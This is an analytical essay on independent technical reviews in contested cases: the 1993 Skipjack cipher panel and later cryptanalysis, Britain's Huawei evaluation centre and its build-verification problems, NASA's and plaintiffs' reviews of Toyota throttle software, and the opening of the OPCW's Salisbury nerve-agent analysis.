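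### Why the cipher's strength did not depend on secrecy

If Skipjack's security had depended on keeping its design secret, a single leak would have exposed every call. The panel therefore assumed that the attacker already knew the design. Such an attacker would still have to try every key, so keeping the design secret did not protect callers.

Brickell and colleagues gave two other reasons for keeping Skipjack secret. Someone who knew the design could build devices that worked with Clipper phones but left out the data officials needed for wiretaps. Publication could also reveal techniques that the NSA used in ciphers for classified information.

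Both reasons are plausible, but the panel went further and concluded that the design "must be classified" to protect law enforcement and national security. Cryptographers are well placed to judge whether a cipher is strong, but not whether wiretaps or the NSA's techniques justify keeping it secret. On that question, the panel mostly repeated the government's position with the authority of outside experts.

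### The limits of the review

Rotenberg and his CPSR colleagues had objected to the process before the panel reported. They accepted that experts might find the cipher sound and free of trap doors, but argued that the process would still be a poor way to set a public standard, because sceptics would "remain in the dark" about the design. Other cryptographers couldn't repeat the panel's analysis or look for attacks it had missed, whereas anyone can do both with the lattice papers that a panel of cryptographers reviewed in 2026.

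The panel's purpose was also open to question. NIST told CPSR that it had convened the panel so that independent experts could satisfy themselves about the cipher, "in order to encourage widespread acceptance of it in the marketplace" (quoted in Sobel, 1993, *NIST Explains Clipper "Review"*). NIST argued that because the panel was not convened to give advice, a law opening advisory committees to public scrutiny did not apply. A government that convenes a panel to reassure customers has reason to choose members who are likely to give a favorable review, though this does not mean that the members were insincere.

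In *Requesting all records of the Clipper review panel*, Gilmore (1993) drafted a request for documents on how officials had selected the panel's members and run its meetings. When CPSR made a similar request, NIST released only the invitation letter and said that any records prepared for the experts would be at the NSA, the agency whose cipher was under review.

Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA Data Security sold a competing encryption product, told Gomes that there were "a million other places" to interfere with messages, including the Clipper chip's hardware. Despite his commercial interest, he was right that a sound cipher does not guarantee a sound chip. The interim report does not describe any comparison between a finished chip's output and the design the reviewers had studied, and buyers could not make the comparison themselves because the design was secret.

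In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the system built around Skipjack that could let users evade the government's access to their messages. The panel's interim report had not covered this. The NSA had briefed the panel on the access system, and the panel had begun to examine it, but left its findings on the whole system for a final report because parts were still being designed. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* quotes Blaze as writing that nothing in his work affected the system's strength from the users' point of view. His discovery therefore shows that the panel's verdict on Skipjack was narrow, but does not contradict it.

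The review did not settle the dispute. Businesses boycotted Clipper, and it was defunct within three years. Many opponents objected mainly to the government having access to the keys, and no finding about the cipher could have resolved that objection.

### What cryptographers found after 1998

On 23 June 1998 the Defense Department announced that the NSA had declassified Skipjack. The department's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) explains that companies could now build the cipher into software and smartcards that worked with the department's security cards. Five years earlier the panel had accepted that publishing Skipjack would harm national security. With Clipper gone, the worry about wiretaps had largely disappeared, and the government had a practical reason to publish.

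Skipjack scrambles each block of a message in 32 rounds. Cryptographers often test a cipher by attacking versions with fewer rounds, to see how much protection the full version has to spare. In *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998), Biham, Biryukov and colleagues described an attack on a 16-round version, which they found within hours of the cipher's publication, and suggested that the cipher might not have a large safety margin.

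They were right, and within about two months Biham, Biryukov and Shamir had an attack on 31 rounds, which they describe in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005). If two messages differ in a certain way at the start of one stretch of 24 rounds, they can never differ in a certain other way at the end. The attacker can discard any key that would imply this impossible result. This eliminates about seven-eighths of the keys, and the attacker tries the rest one at a time.

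The attack takes about 2⁷⁸ steps, compared with 2⁸⁰ for trying every key, so it is only four times faster. It also needs more than two million terabytes of memory, and the target's device must encrypt at least 17 billion messages of the attacker's choosing, so nobody could have used it to listen to a telephone call.

The method fails against the full cipher. With the 32nd round in place, each pair of messages eliminates only about 2¹⁶ keys but takes as much work as 2²⁷ encryptions. Eliminating a key this way takes about 2,000 times as much work as trying it.

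Other cryptographers announced an attack on 28 rounds, but in 2001 Louis Granboulan found that it did not work. Open review produces mistakes too, but outsiders can find and correct them. If the panel had made a similar mistake in 1993, only people with clearance could have found it.

The panel's conclusion about shortcut attacks has held up well. A contributor to a mailing list (*cryptography Digest, Vol 16, Issue 11*) wrote that nobody had publicly broken Skipjack, except in the sense that an 80-bit key is now too short. Publishing the cipher did not expose a practical attack, which supports the panel's conclusion about secrecy.

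However, the panel did not indicate how narrow the safety margin was. Biham and colleagues also found that removing three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, which combine two strings of bits, leaves a version that a personal computer can break in seconds. This seems to strengthen Bidzos's point about hardware, because a chip that departed very slightly from the approved design could offer almost no protection. The panel could have reported how many rounds its best attack would get through, which would have been more useful to buyers than "no significant risk".

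Schneier thought the margin was a single round either because the NSA did not know about the 31-round attack, or because it knew and could calculate exactly how many rounds it needed. If the NSA knew, the panel was right to trust its evaluators. Otherwise, dozens of those evaluators had missed an important line of attack, and the panel's verdict was correct partly by luck.

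## Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei equipment

The Skipjack panel's interim report did not describe any check that finished chips matched the approved design. Britain spent years trying to do that kind of check on telephone and broadband equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei.

US officials warned allies to keep Huawei out of 5G, then the newest generation of mobile networks, because of the company's close links to the Chinese government. Express & Star's *Huawei risk can be mitigated, cyber security experts say* (2020) reported that Huawei denied being a security risk. Britain already had Huawei equipment in its networks, and its government had been managing the risk since about 2004. Britain was neither the accuser nor the accused, but its officials had a stake in the dispute because they worked closely with American intelligence agencies and had also let the equipment in.

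### Who ran the centre and who paid for it

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and funded it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, directed its technical work and decided which products mattered to national security.

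The centre had about 40 staff. Each needed the same level of security clearance as a British intelligence officer. Clearance typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they received it. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave. Huawei gave the centre its source code, the text that programmers write, and sent its own security teams to approve the building where the centre kept it.

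In 2014 the government added an oversight board to check that the centre was competent and independent of Huawei's headquarters. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* lists the head of the NCSC as chair, a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair, and, as other members, two more Huawei managers, the centre's director, civil servants, and representatives of the network operators BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say in a disagreement.

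Huawei's seats on the board may have let it soften some wording. But the board's members, including Huawei's, agreed unanimously on reports that were very damaging to the company, including one that described "serious and systematic defects" in its engineering. Findings that the company has accepted are harder to dismiss as American propaganda. The board also decided that its reports needed no confidential annex, so the public got the full assessment, though not the details of individual flaws.

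The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. The government funded the audits, and the staff who carried them out had security clearance. They examined budgets, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting, and found no major concerns, but they did report some minor problems. In 2019 the centre sent Huawei three reports on low-impact flaws before it sent them to the NCSC or the operators. In 2020 Huawei delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late.

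The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) disclosed a more serious problem, a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre inspected. The board did not describe the contract, but it insisted that the NCSC alone must make that choice. A company with influence over the choice could keep some products from being examined without interfering in any inspection.

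The NCSC, not Ernst & Young, assessed the quality of the technical work, although the NCSC also directed the centre and had designed the policy that depended on it. Nobody outside the government, Huawei and Huawei's customers regularly checked whether the inspectors were competent.

### From source code to installed software

Each year the NCSC, the operators and the centre drew up a list of products to inspect, aiming to cover every relevant one at least once every two years. The products contained far too much code for 40 people to read, so the analysts scanned all of it with software tools and then examined suspicious parts themselves. They also built copies of the operators' networks in the laboratory, because connecting pieces of equipment that are each safe alone may create new weaknesses.

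In a typical flaw, a program copied an incoming message into memory without checking that it fitted. An attacker could send a message that was too long and overwrite the adjacent memory, sometimes with the attacker's own instructions. The analysts also found weak cryptography and default passwords.

From 2012 the centre reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. Huawei had to know about a flaw to fix it, but if the American suspicion was correct, the Chinese government could also have learned of it before British operators installed the repair. The NCSC could delay giving Huawei the full details when a flaw was of national significance, and it did so in 2019.

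All this work was on source code, but network equipment runs a binary, the machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source. Someone at Huawei could have given the inspectors clean source code and shipped a binary made from something else. To rule this out, the centre had to compile the inspected source itself and show that the result was equivalent to the binary Huawei had released. The board called this "binary equivalence".

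The centre first tried in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the code. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and finished delivering it during 2017, three months ahead of the deadline. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the inspectors had been reading incomplete code for at least six years.

Even with the full code, inspectors could not confirm that it matched the installed software, because Huawei's builds were not repeatable. A build is repeatable if the same source and the same tools always produce the same binary. Suppose inspectors compile a program twice and the results differ in 5,000 places. They then compare one result with the installed software and find 5,003 differences. The extra three could be more variation from the build process or a back door, and the comparison can't show which. A deliberate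 change can be tiny, so inspectors can't ignore small differences unless they can explain them.

The centre found mundane causes. Huawei compiled its products on machines full of code left over from earlier jobs. Some of its compilers were long out of date, and their output could vary with the settings of the machine they ran on. Components with the same version number had different contents. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) concluded that, until Huawei fixed its build process, nobody could be confident that British networks were running the code the centre had examined.

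Huawei made some progress on repeatable builds. One of four trial products had a repeatable build by early 2018, but no operator could install it because it depended on other software versions that British networks did not have. In 2019 the centre verified eight builds. But Huawei had done this work as a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would continue. Operators also used different versions of the same product. Four operators had five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them, and the centre had to analyse each one separately.

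A successful match would show only that the inspectors had read the code from which the binary was built. The product could still be insecure, because a binary can be a faithful translation of bad code.

### What the inspectors found

| Year of work | Product evaluations | Source matched to released software | The board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One of four trial products could be built repeatably | "Only limited assurance" |
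| 2018 | 39 | Checks on the other three unfinished | Limited assurance and "no material progress" |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds | Limited assurance and limited progress |
| 2020 | 24, during the pandemic | Eight builds | "No overall improvement" in quality, but sustained progress on known problems |

The best-documented example is the software for a 4G base station. In 2018 the centre compared two major versions to see whether Huawei's promised improvements had worked. It counted copies of OpenSSL, a free library that many products use to encrypt connections.

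| OpenSSL code in the base station | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, of 4 different releases | 6, of 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, of 14 releases | 17, of 3 releases |

Fragments from ten OpenSSL releases were scattered through both versions of Huawei's software. When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, a manufacturer has to find and replace every affected copy, and Huawei, which had hundreds of copies, evidently had not found them all. The clean-up was a real improvement, but the later version still seemed to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

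The centre also examined one of the base station's circuit boards, which handled traffic from outside. Huawei's own rules required programmers to avoid functions that copy data without checking its size. The board's software called such functions more than 600 times, about 11% of all its calls to functions that copy data. For a related group of functions that copy text, the share was 22%.

In some of the code, programmers had written functions with "safe" in their names that simply called the unsafe versions. The board thought developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". This is evidence that they meant to deceive someone, probably Huawei's own quality checkers. A spy would have little reason to mislabel functions in code that British inspectors were going to read.

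Many products also relied on an old operating system whose supplier would end normal support in 2020. The system kept all programs in one shared area of memory, so an attacker who got into one could reach the others. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25%.

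In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line broadband equipment, and operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action to protect their networks. Huawei repaired the flaws on time, but the repair added a command that could switch off other layers of protection.

The centre reported several hundred flaws and other issues to operators in 2018, and considerably more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection and a few badly written components, not to a decline in quality. The total is also hard to interpret because the board's remit covered only Huawei, so it published no results from the same tests on a rival such as Ericsson or Nokia. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, did make a comparison, telling the BBC that Huawei's security was "like nothing else" and resembled engineering from the year 2000, as quoted in Silicon UK's *NCSC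 Expert Calls Huawei Security 'Very, Very Shoddy'*. He was well placed to know, but outsiders could not check his judgement as they could check a count.

The board used the phrase "limited assurance" to mean that Huawei's way of developing software made the risks hard to manage over the long term. It stressed in 2019 that it was not commenting on how secure British networks were at the time, and that they were no more vulnerable than the year before. Even limited assurance was possible only because the centre understood the defects so well.

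Huawei rejected many of these findings when the centre wrote them up in 2016. By the end of 2018 it had accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering. The board called this a proposed budget for unspecified activities and noted that Huawei had made similar commitments in 2012 with no discernible effect. In 2020 the NCSC still had not seen a credible plan.

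### Poor engineering and the allegation of state access

The centre found poor engineering in Huawei's equipment, while the Americans alleged that China could use the equipment against Huawei's customers. The NCSC wrote in both 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, which Levy called "just poor engineering". The NCSC's head, Ciaran Martin, also reported no evidence of spying tied to Huawei, according to PortSwigger's *Security concerns but no evidence of spying tied to Chinese vendor*.

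Both sides found support in the 2019 report. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), thought the report strengthened American concerns with significant technical detail. Huawei (2019) said the report proved that its equipment had no back doors.

Skadden's reading is partly reasonable, because any capable attacker, including Chinese intelligence, could exploit the flaws. But the same would be true of badly written software in Swedish equipment, so the flaws are not evidence that Huawei was helping the Chinese government.

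Huawei's reading is much weaker. The NCSC gave its view of the defects that the centre had found, but did not certify that there were no others. The same report warned that the source code the centre inspected might not be the code in the networks, so Huawei can't cite the inspection as proof that its products are clean.

The NCSC was probably too confident in January 2020, when it said that the arrangements ensured that any hidden malicious functions could be detected. By then the centre had matched eight builds, up from one, but it had not matched everything in use. A back door can also look exactly like a mistake. For example, a default password left in by a careless programmer works the same way as one left in at a spy's request. One deliberate flaw among several hundred accidental ones would be very hard to recognise.

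Records of who added a piece of code, when and on whose instructions could also help investigators separate accident from intent, by letting them look for a pattern or question the programmer. The NCSC expected Huawei to be able to trace both code and coders, but it had little confidence that the company could establish the root causes of its flaws. Huawei's disorder made an accidental explanation more plausible, but it also meant that much of the evidence needed to confirm that explanation was missing.

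Inspecting code cannot establish a company's future intent. The NCSC (2020) classed Huawei as a "high risk vendor" partly because of a Chinese law of 2017 under which, it said, the government could order the company to act against Britain. It also cited its assessment that the Chinese state had attacked British interests online and would continue to do so. Even if Huawei's programmers were honest when their code was inspected, the company could later receive such an order and carry it out through a software update or through the staff who repaired its equipment.

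Repeated inspections would make it harder to add malicious code through an update, since the code would have to get past the centre. This works only if the centre inspects every update and matches it to the inspected source code before operators install it, but the centre's target was one evaluation per product every two years.

Huawei could fairly object that it had no way to disprove an accusation about what it might do in the future. The same suspicion could apply to any supplier whose government has offensive hackers and coercive laws. Brian Honan, an Irish security consultant quoted by PortSwigger, thought it naive to assume that only China would take advantage of its manufacturers, and wanted operators to assess all equipment for risk.

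In January 2020 the NCSC advised British operators on how to limit the damage Huawei could do if its intentions changed. It said they should keep high-risk vendors out of the most sensitive parts of their networks, including the core, and away from certain sites important to national security. Elsewhere in a 5G network, such a vendor should supply no more than 35% of any type of equipment. This was sensible because the limits reduce the harm from an attack whether or not anyone can predict Huawei's behaviour. The American government had wanted Huawei excluded altogether.

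### How American sanctions changed the decision

Six months later, on 14 July 2020, the British government reversed its position and announced that operators would have to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and remove what they had by 2027. The centre had not found a back door in the meantime, and the oversight board had no input into the decision.

American export law had changed. The US had put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, but the company avoided much of the effect by designing its own chips. On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department, which would use export controls against Fable 5 six years later, extended the rules so that factories anywhere needed a licence to make those chips for Huawei with American technology.

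In its July analysis, the NCSC said Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' processors or try to create chips with tools that contained no American technology, a task it called "truly Herculean". Either way, Britain would get hurriedly redesigned equipment, and in the second case the centre would also have to inspect unfamiliar design tools. The NCSC expected this to be extremely challenging and perhaps impossible. According to Hansard's *UK Telecommunications* (2020), the minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, gave Parliament the same reason, saying that Britain could no longer be confident of guaranteeing the security of future 5G equipment affected by the rules.

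The centre's findings still mattered, because the NCSC doubted that Huawei could redesign its products safely after seeing how it wrote software. The NCSC might have been more willing to trust a company with a better record. But it had already known about the poor engineering in January, when it judged the risk manageable. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the decision had more to do with sanctions and supply than with a fundamental rethink of technical security. Conservative MPs had also been pressing for a ban, which made the NCSC's conclusion convenient for the prime minister.

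The sanctions also threatened the centre directly. It was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the blacklist, so Huawei could no longer send it the affected products or their binaries. The NCSC wrote that this prevented the centre from operating effectively. The rules seem to have been aimed at Huawei's chips, not at British inspectors, but the US government, a party to the dispute, had still disabled the evaluator without challenging any of its findings. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list, and the inspections continued.

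The decision was least convincing in requiring operators to remove equipment they had already installed. Alan Woodward, a professor of cyber security quoted by the New Statesman, pointed out that the centre had already vetted this equipment, and the NCSC's July advice still treated its risks as manageable. The NCSC worried that future sanctions could stop Huawei from repairing old equipment, which is a good reason to have a replacement ready but is unrelated to whether the Chinese government had access.

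## NASA's study of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars

In 2010, NASA engineers looked for a fault that could make Toyota cars accelerate by themselves. They faced a difficulty similar to that of Huawei's inspectors, who could not prove that the company's equipment contained no back door.

In older cars, a mechanical linkage connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, a valve that controls engine power by regulating airflow. Toyota replaced this linkage in its Camry with sensors, a computer and a motor, starting with the 2002 model. Some drivers whose cars had sped up unexpectedly blamed the electronics, as did several outside experts. Toyota had recalled nearly eight million American vehicles because pedals could stick or catch on floor mats, but it denied any electronic fault. In a statement quoted in Auto Remarketing's *Judge Says Toyota Suit Can Move Forward*, it accused lawyers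 suing it of "chasing a phantom theory".

In February 2010 members of Congress asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, to find out whether electronics or software could be responsible. The agency's defects office had no software engineers, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of both Toyota and NHTSA. In March the agency brought in the NASA Engineering and Safety Center.

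The government and Toyota largely agreed, and the doubters were drivers and outside experts, so this was not strictly a dispute between the two. NASA had no stake in car sales. But NHTSA, which commissioned the study and paid for most or all of it, had spent three years treating the problem as one of floor mats and pedals. It would have been embarrassed if the cause had been electronic.

### Reading the code on Toyota's premises

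NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) says the team had unrestricted access to the throttle system's design and source code. According to NASA's software appendix, the engineers read the code in rooms Toyota controlled, on computers Toyota supplied, and agreed not to take code or design documents away. One room was near Toyota's US headquarters in Torrance, California. The other was at the law firm Bowman and Brooke, which a protective order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California lists as lead defence counsel in the injury and death cases against Toyota.

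Toyota seems to have been helpful. Its engineers met NASA's team several times a day and answered more than 100 formal requests, with colleagues in Japan working on them overnight. It also flew in specialists for a week or two at a time. But the team relied on some facts from Toyota without checking them independently, and at least one was later disputed.

The software work lasted from mid-April to mid-August 2010. Toyota provided code for several models, but because time was short, the team concentrated on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, which had a consistently high rate of complaints.

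The published appendix has blank passages, and NASA disguised the names of some functions to protect Toyota's intellectual property. One blank covers the number of separate tasks that the software runs. Less than three years later, an expert witness's trial slides gave that number as 24, so this redaction was probably unnecessary. A library catalogue lists the companion report, NHTSA's *Technical assessment of Toyota electronic throttle control (ETC) systems* (2011), as redacted too. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

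### What NASA tested

The engine software had more than 280,000 lines of code. The team scanned it with three programs that look for common coding mistakes, which tended to flag different problems. It also built working models of the throttle functions and compared their behaviour with that of real components. For the parts most likely to open the throttle, it used a model checker, which is designed to explore every possible sequence of events in a program. The checker found some potential problems, but all of them required unrealistic delays and none led to unintended acceleration.

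NHTSA bought six cars from owners who had complained and supplied them to NASA. NASA exposed the cars to radio interference at 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with about 30 in typical certification tests. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened.

NASA's team found a fault in one pedal. A tin whisker, a fine crystal that can grow from tin plating, had partly short-circuited the pedal's two sensors. In some conditions, a car with this fault responded jerkily and could reach full throttle when the driver pressed the pedal slowly, but it slowed when the driver let go.

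David Gilbert, a professor, had proposed that two electrical faults together could imitate a driver pressing the accelerator. NASA confirmed that this was possible in principle. But the computer would store an error code unless the faults had precise resistances and occurred in the right order. Warranty records did not show the error codes that NASA would have expected if such faults were common.

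NASA also studied complaints to NHTSA, which received 426,911 from 2000 to 2010. Of these, 9,698 concerned unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those involved Toyotas. Complaints did not consistently rise when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle, but they did rise after publicity. This is good evidence against a common electronic fault, but much weaker evidence against a rare one.

### "No evidence" and "no cause"

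NASA found no proof that the electronics had caused the large throttle openings drivers described, and its tests did not suggest they were a likely cause. It added that this "does not mean it could not occur", and elsewhere that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". The team found single faults that could open the throttle slightly, by less than 5 degrees in most cases and 15 in one, but drivers could overcome them by braking or releasing the accelerator.

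The U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, announced the results on 8 February 2011. Michael Kirsch, who helped lead the NASA team, said it had "found no evidence" that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." He repeated this to the Washington Post and added "Period", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

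Kirsch described the result of a search, but LaHood made a claim about the cars that NASA had explicitly declined to make. The department's plans were more cautious than his words. It was considering rules that would require event recorders in all new cars, along with systems that let the brake override the accelerator. Such systems protect drivers whether a floor mat or a software fault causes the acceleration.

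Road testing could hardly have justified LaHood's claim. NASA estimated that drivers typically reported one unintended acceleration per 1.4 billion miles. Toyota reported 35 million miles of system testing between 2005 and 2010. Even if electronics had caused every reported case, testers would have expected 0.025 cases over that distance and had a 97.5% chance of seeing none. Zero failures only put an upper limit on the rate, as in the sixty-flaw test of Fable 5 described earlier.

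Analysing the code can reveal faults too rare to appear on the road, but NASA did not finish that work. Its timing tool could not handle several tasks running at once. Some functions called themselves through a chain of other functions, which can exhaust memory. The team analysed only part of this code. NASA had data from only one Toyota test of how the car behaved when its computer restarted while the car was being driven. By mid-July the team had begun to assemble the main chip's software for automated testing, too late to get more than intermediate results. NASA listed most of this as work still to do, but LaHood did not mention it.

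### The plaintiffs' code room

People suing Toyota obtained a second review of the code through the courts. A protective order lets one side in a lawsuit examine the other's confidential material but limits who may see it and how they may use it. The plaintiffs' lawyers hired Michael Barr, a specialist in the software built into machines. Barr (2013) wrote in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* that he had led a team of seven engineers since January 2012.

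The engineers worked in a secure room in Maryland. According to Safety Research & Strategies, it was the size of a hotel room and had five cubicles, and guards made sure nobody wore a belt or watch or carried paper in or out. These rules seem to have been stricter than NASA's, but the engineers had much more time than NASA did.

| | NASA | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by | Mostly NHTSA | Lawyers suing Toyota |
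| Time with the code | 4 months | About 18 months |
| Cars | Mainly the 2005 Camry | Several models from about 2002 to 2010 |
| Code for the chip that monitors the main processor | Not provided, according to Barr | Provided |

Barr was not neutral, and had a reason to look for faults and present them as serious. But this also gave his team a reason to keep looking after NASA stopped, and a court could order Toyota to let them continue.

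### What Barr's team claimed to find

In the slides for his 2013 trial testimony in Bookout v. Toyota (*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*), Barr argued that one memory error could make the car accelerate. One of the software's 24 tasks, which the court called Task X to keep its name secret, calculated the throttle opening, ran the cruise control and contained most of the fail-safes. If an error stopped Task X, another task would keep the throttle open, and the fail-safes in Task X would stop too.

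NASA thought that a wrong value would have to persist to explain drivers' reports, but the software recalculated most values at least every 16 milliseconds. If Task X had stopped, it could not have recalculated anything, which is a good answer to this part of NASA's reasoning.

Barr also disputed NASA's account of the car's memory. Electrical noise or a cosmic ray occasionally flips a bit in a computer's memory, changing a one to a zero or a zero to a one. Error detection and correction (EDAC) hardware repairs single flipped bits. NASA's report describes EDAC as part of the car's protection, but Barr testified that the 2005 Camry did not have it and that Toyota had told NASA by email that it did.

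| Subject | NASA's report | Barr's slides |
|---|---|---|
| EDAC | Present | Absent from the main processor |
| Backup copies of important values | Protect throttle control variables | Missing for the value that sets the throttle angle |
| Use of the stack, a 4,096-byte area of working memory | 1,688 bytes (41%), a Toyota figure that left out self-calling functions | 94%, before counting those functions |
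| Watchdog, which restarts a stalled computer | The lowest-priority task has to keep resetting it | A timer resets it, so most tasks can stop without triggering it |

If Barr is right, the mistake about EDAC came from Toyota, and NASA repeated it as fact. A false answer can damage a neutral study more than a refusal, because the evaluators don't know that anything is missing. The stack figure also came from Toyota, but NASA had reported that the calculation was incomplete. NASA could have checked the other two points in the code, so if it got them wrong, Toyota's answers were not the only problem.

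A third team with access to the code and the chip could probably answer these factual questions in a few weeks. The public could read Barr's slides and drafts of his testimony, but not the code.

Engineers working for the plaintiffs also tested what happened when software tasks stopped. For 15 of the 24 tasks, the car did not detect the failure in at least one test. In one test of Task X, with the cruise control set to 68 mph, the car went above 90 mph and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

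The tests are much better evidence than counts of untidy code. They support Barr's claim that a stopped task could cause dangerous acceleration, but they do not show whether, or how often, Task X stops in ordinary driving. Heath Raftery, an engineer who skimmed the trial transcript, wrote in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)* (2013) that Barr had made a very convincing case that the code was unsatisfactory. It is easier to establish that code is unsatisfactory than to establish what caused a particular crash.

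### Toyota's answer and the verdict

In a related case, Toyota argued that a stopped software task could not cause sustained acceleration, because pressing the brake properly would always close a stuck throttle. Barr's slides partly support this, showing that if Task X stopped while the driver's foot was off the brake, pressing the pedal would trigger a fail-safe. But if the driver was already braking, even lightly, the fail-safe would act only after the driver fully released the pedal, which few people would think to do in a car that was speeding up.

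Toyota could also point out that brakes slow a car even when the throttle is open. NHTSA showed that a six-cylinder 2005 Camry travelling at up to 30 mph could meet the federal minimum for braking with its throttle open 35 degrees and without power assistance to the brakes. But the driver had to press the brake pedal with 112 pounds of force, and the test provides little evidence about braking at higher speeds or with the throttle open wider.

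The crash in the Bookout case happened in September 2007, when Jean Bookout, 76, was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry that, by her account, would not slow down. She pulled the parking brake, but the car crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died, and Bookout was badly hurt. According to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013), Barr told the court that Bookout had not pressed the wrong pedal.

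Barr thought it more likely than not that Task X had stopped. He inferred this mainly by eliminating the alternatives, citing Schwarz's account of Bookout braking, the distance the car had travelled and the lack of any sign of a mechanical fault. But he conceded in his slides that he could not identify the specific software defect with certainty, and he did not report there that anyone had reproduced the crash from a fault that arose by itself.

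In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard". Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Graham Esdale, said the jury was persuaded partly by two skid marks, the longer of them 150 feet, because they showed that Bookout was braking. The rear tyres left the marks, which fits her use of the parking brake. The marks are good evidence that she was trying to stop, but they don't show which pedal her foot was on. Jurors could have been persuaded by the marks as much as by the evidence about Task X, so the verdict does not establish that software caused the crash.

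A federal judge, James Selna, was more selective about the software evidence in a case over another 2005 Camry, driven by Ida St. John. In May 2013, sixteen months after Barr's team started, the plaintiffs' experts found what they called a "full throttle bug", which they said could open the throttle to 84 degrees even in a stationary car. In *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (2013), Selna threw out Barr's report on the bug because it came after the court's deadlines. In October he also excluded testimony about the bug because the experts could have tested it but had not, according to Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (2013).

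Excluding the testimony was reasonable, but the timing weakens the case for treating NASA's result as final. If the bug was real, a team looking for exactly this kind of fault took four times as long to find it as NASA had for its study.

Selna still let the design claim go to trial. He held that the plaintiff did not have to identify one precise defect, partly because the car could not record such failures. Toyota later settled more than 250 injury and death claims, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Unfortunate Chapter Continues*.

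A lack of records limited every investigation of these crashes. The 2005 Camry's event recorder stored no data from before a crash, and its computer did not log restarts. A crash caused by pressing the wrong pedal and one caused by Task X stopping could both leave no error code. NASA could not have determined which had happened to Bookout, even with unlimited time and all of the code.

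## International inspectors' analysis of the Salisbury nerve agent

A poisoning in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018 left chemical traces that laboratories could still identify nearly three weeks later, whereas the Toyota crashes left investigators with too few records. International inspectors confirmed what the poison was but could not determine from the traces who had made or used it.

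On 4 March Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, fell seriously ill with his daughter Yulia. A police officer, Nick Bailey, was also exposed. Scientists at Porton Down, a British defence laboratory, identified a nerve agent, and on 12 March the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament that it was a Novichok, one of a family of chemical weapons developed in a secret Soviet programme. She thought it "highly likely" that Russia was responsible. According to McLeish, in *The Skripal case*, she based this on the identification of the agent, Russia's ability to make it, Russia's record of assassinations, and an assessment that Russia saw some defectors as legitimate targets.

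Russia denied involvement. It said that it had never developed or produced Novichoks, that many countries could make them, and that the affair looked like a provocation by British special services.

Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats, and 27 other countries and NATO expelled more than 150 in the following weeks. Most of these governments had announced their expulsions by 26 March, before any outside laboratory had reported a result.

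### What Britain asked the inspectors to do

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty that bans chemical weapons, and both Britain and Russia are members. Porton Down's identification came from the government accusing Russia, so Britain had good reason to want confirmation from a body that Russia had also joined. Russia had even approved the OPCW's investigative procedures, as The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* points out.

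Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical by analysing samples that the OPCW's own experts had collected, according to the *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018). The inspectors worked separately from the British police and had no mandate to look for a culprit. Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, argued that the treaty did not allow this kind of help, but it explicitly requires the OPCW's staff to provide technical evaluations, including of chemicals not on its lists.

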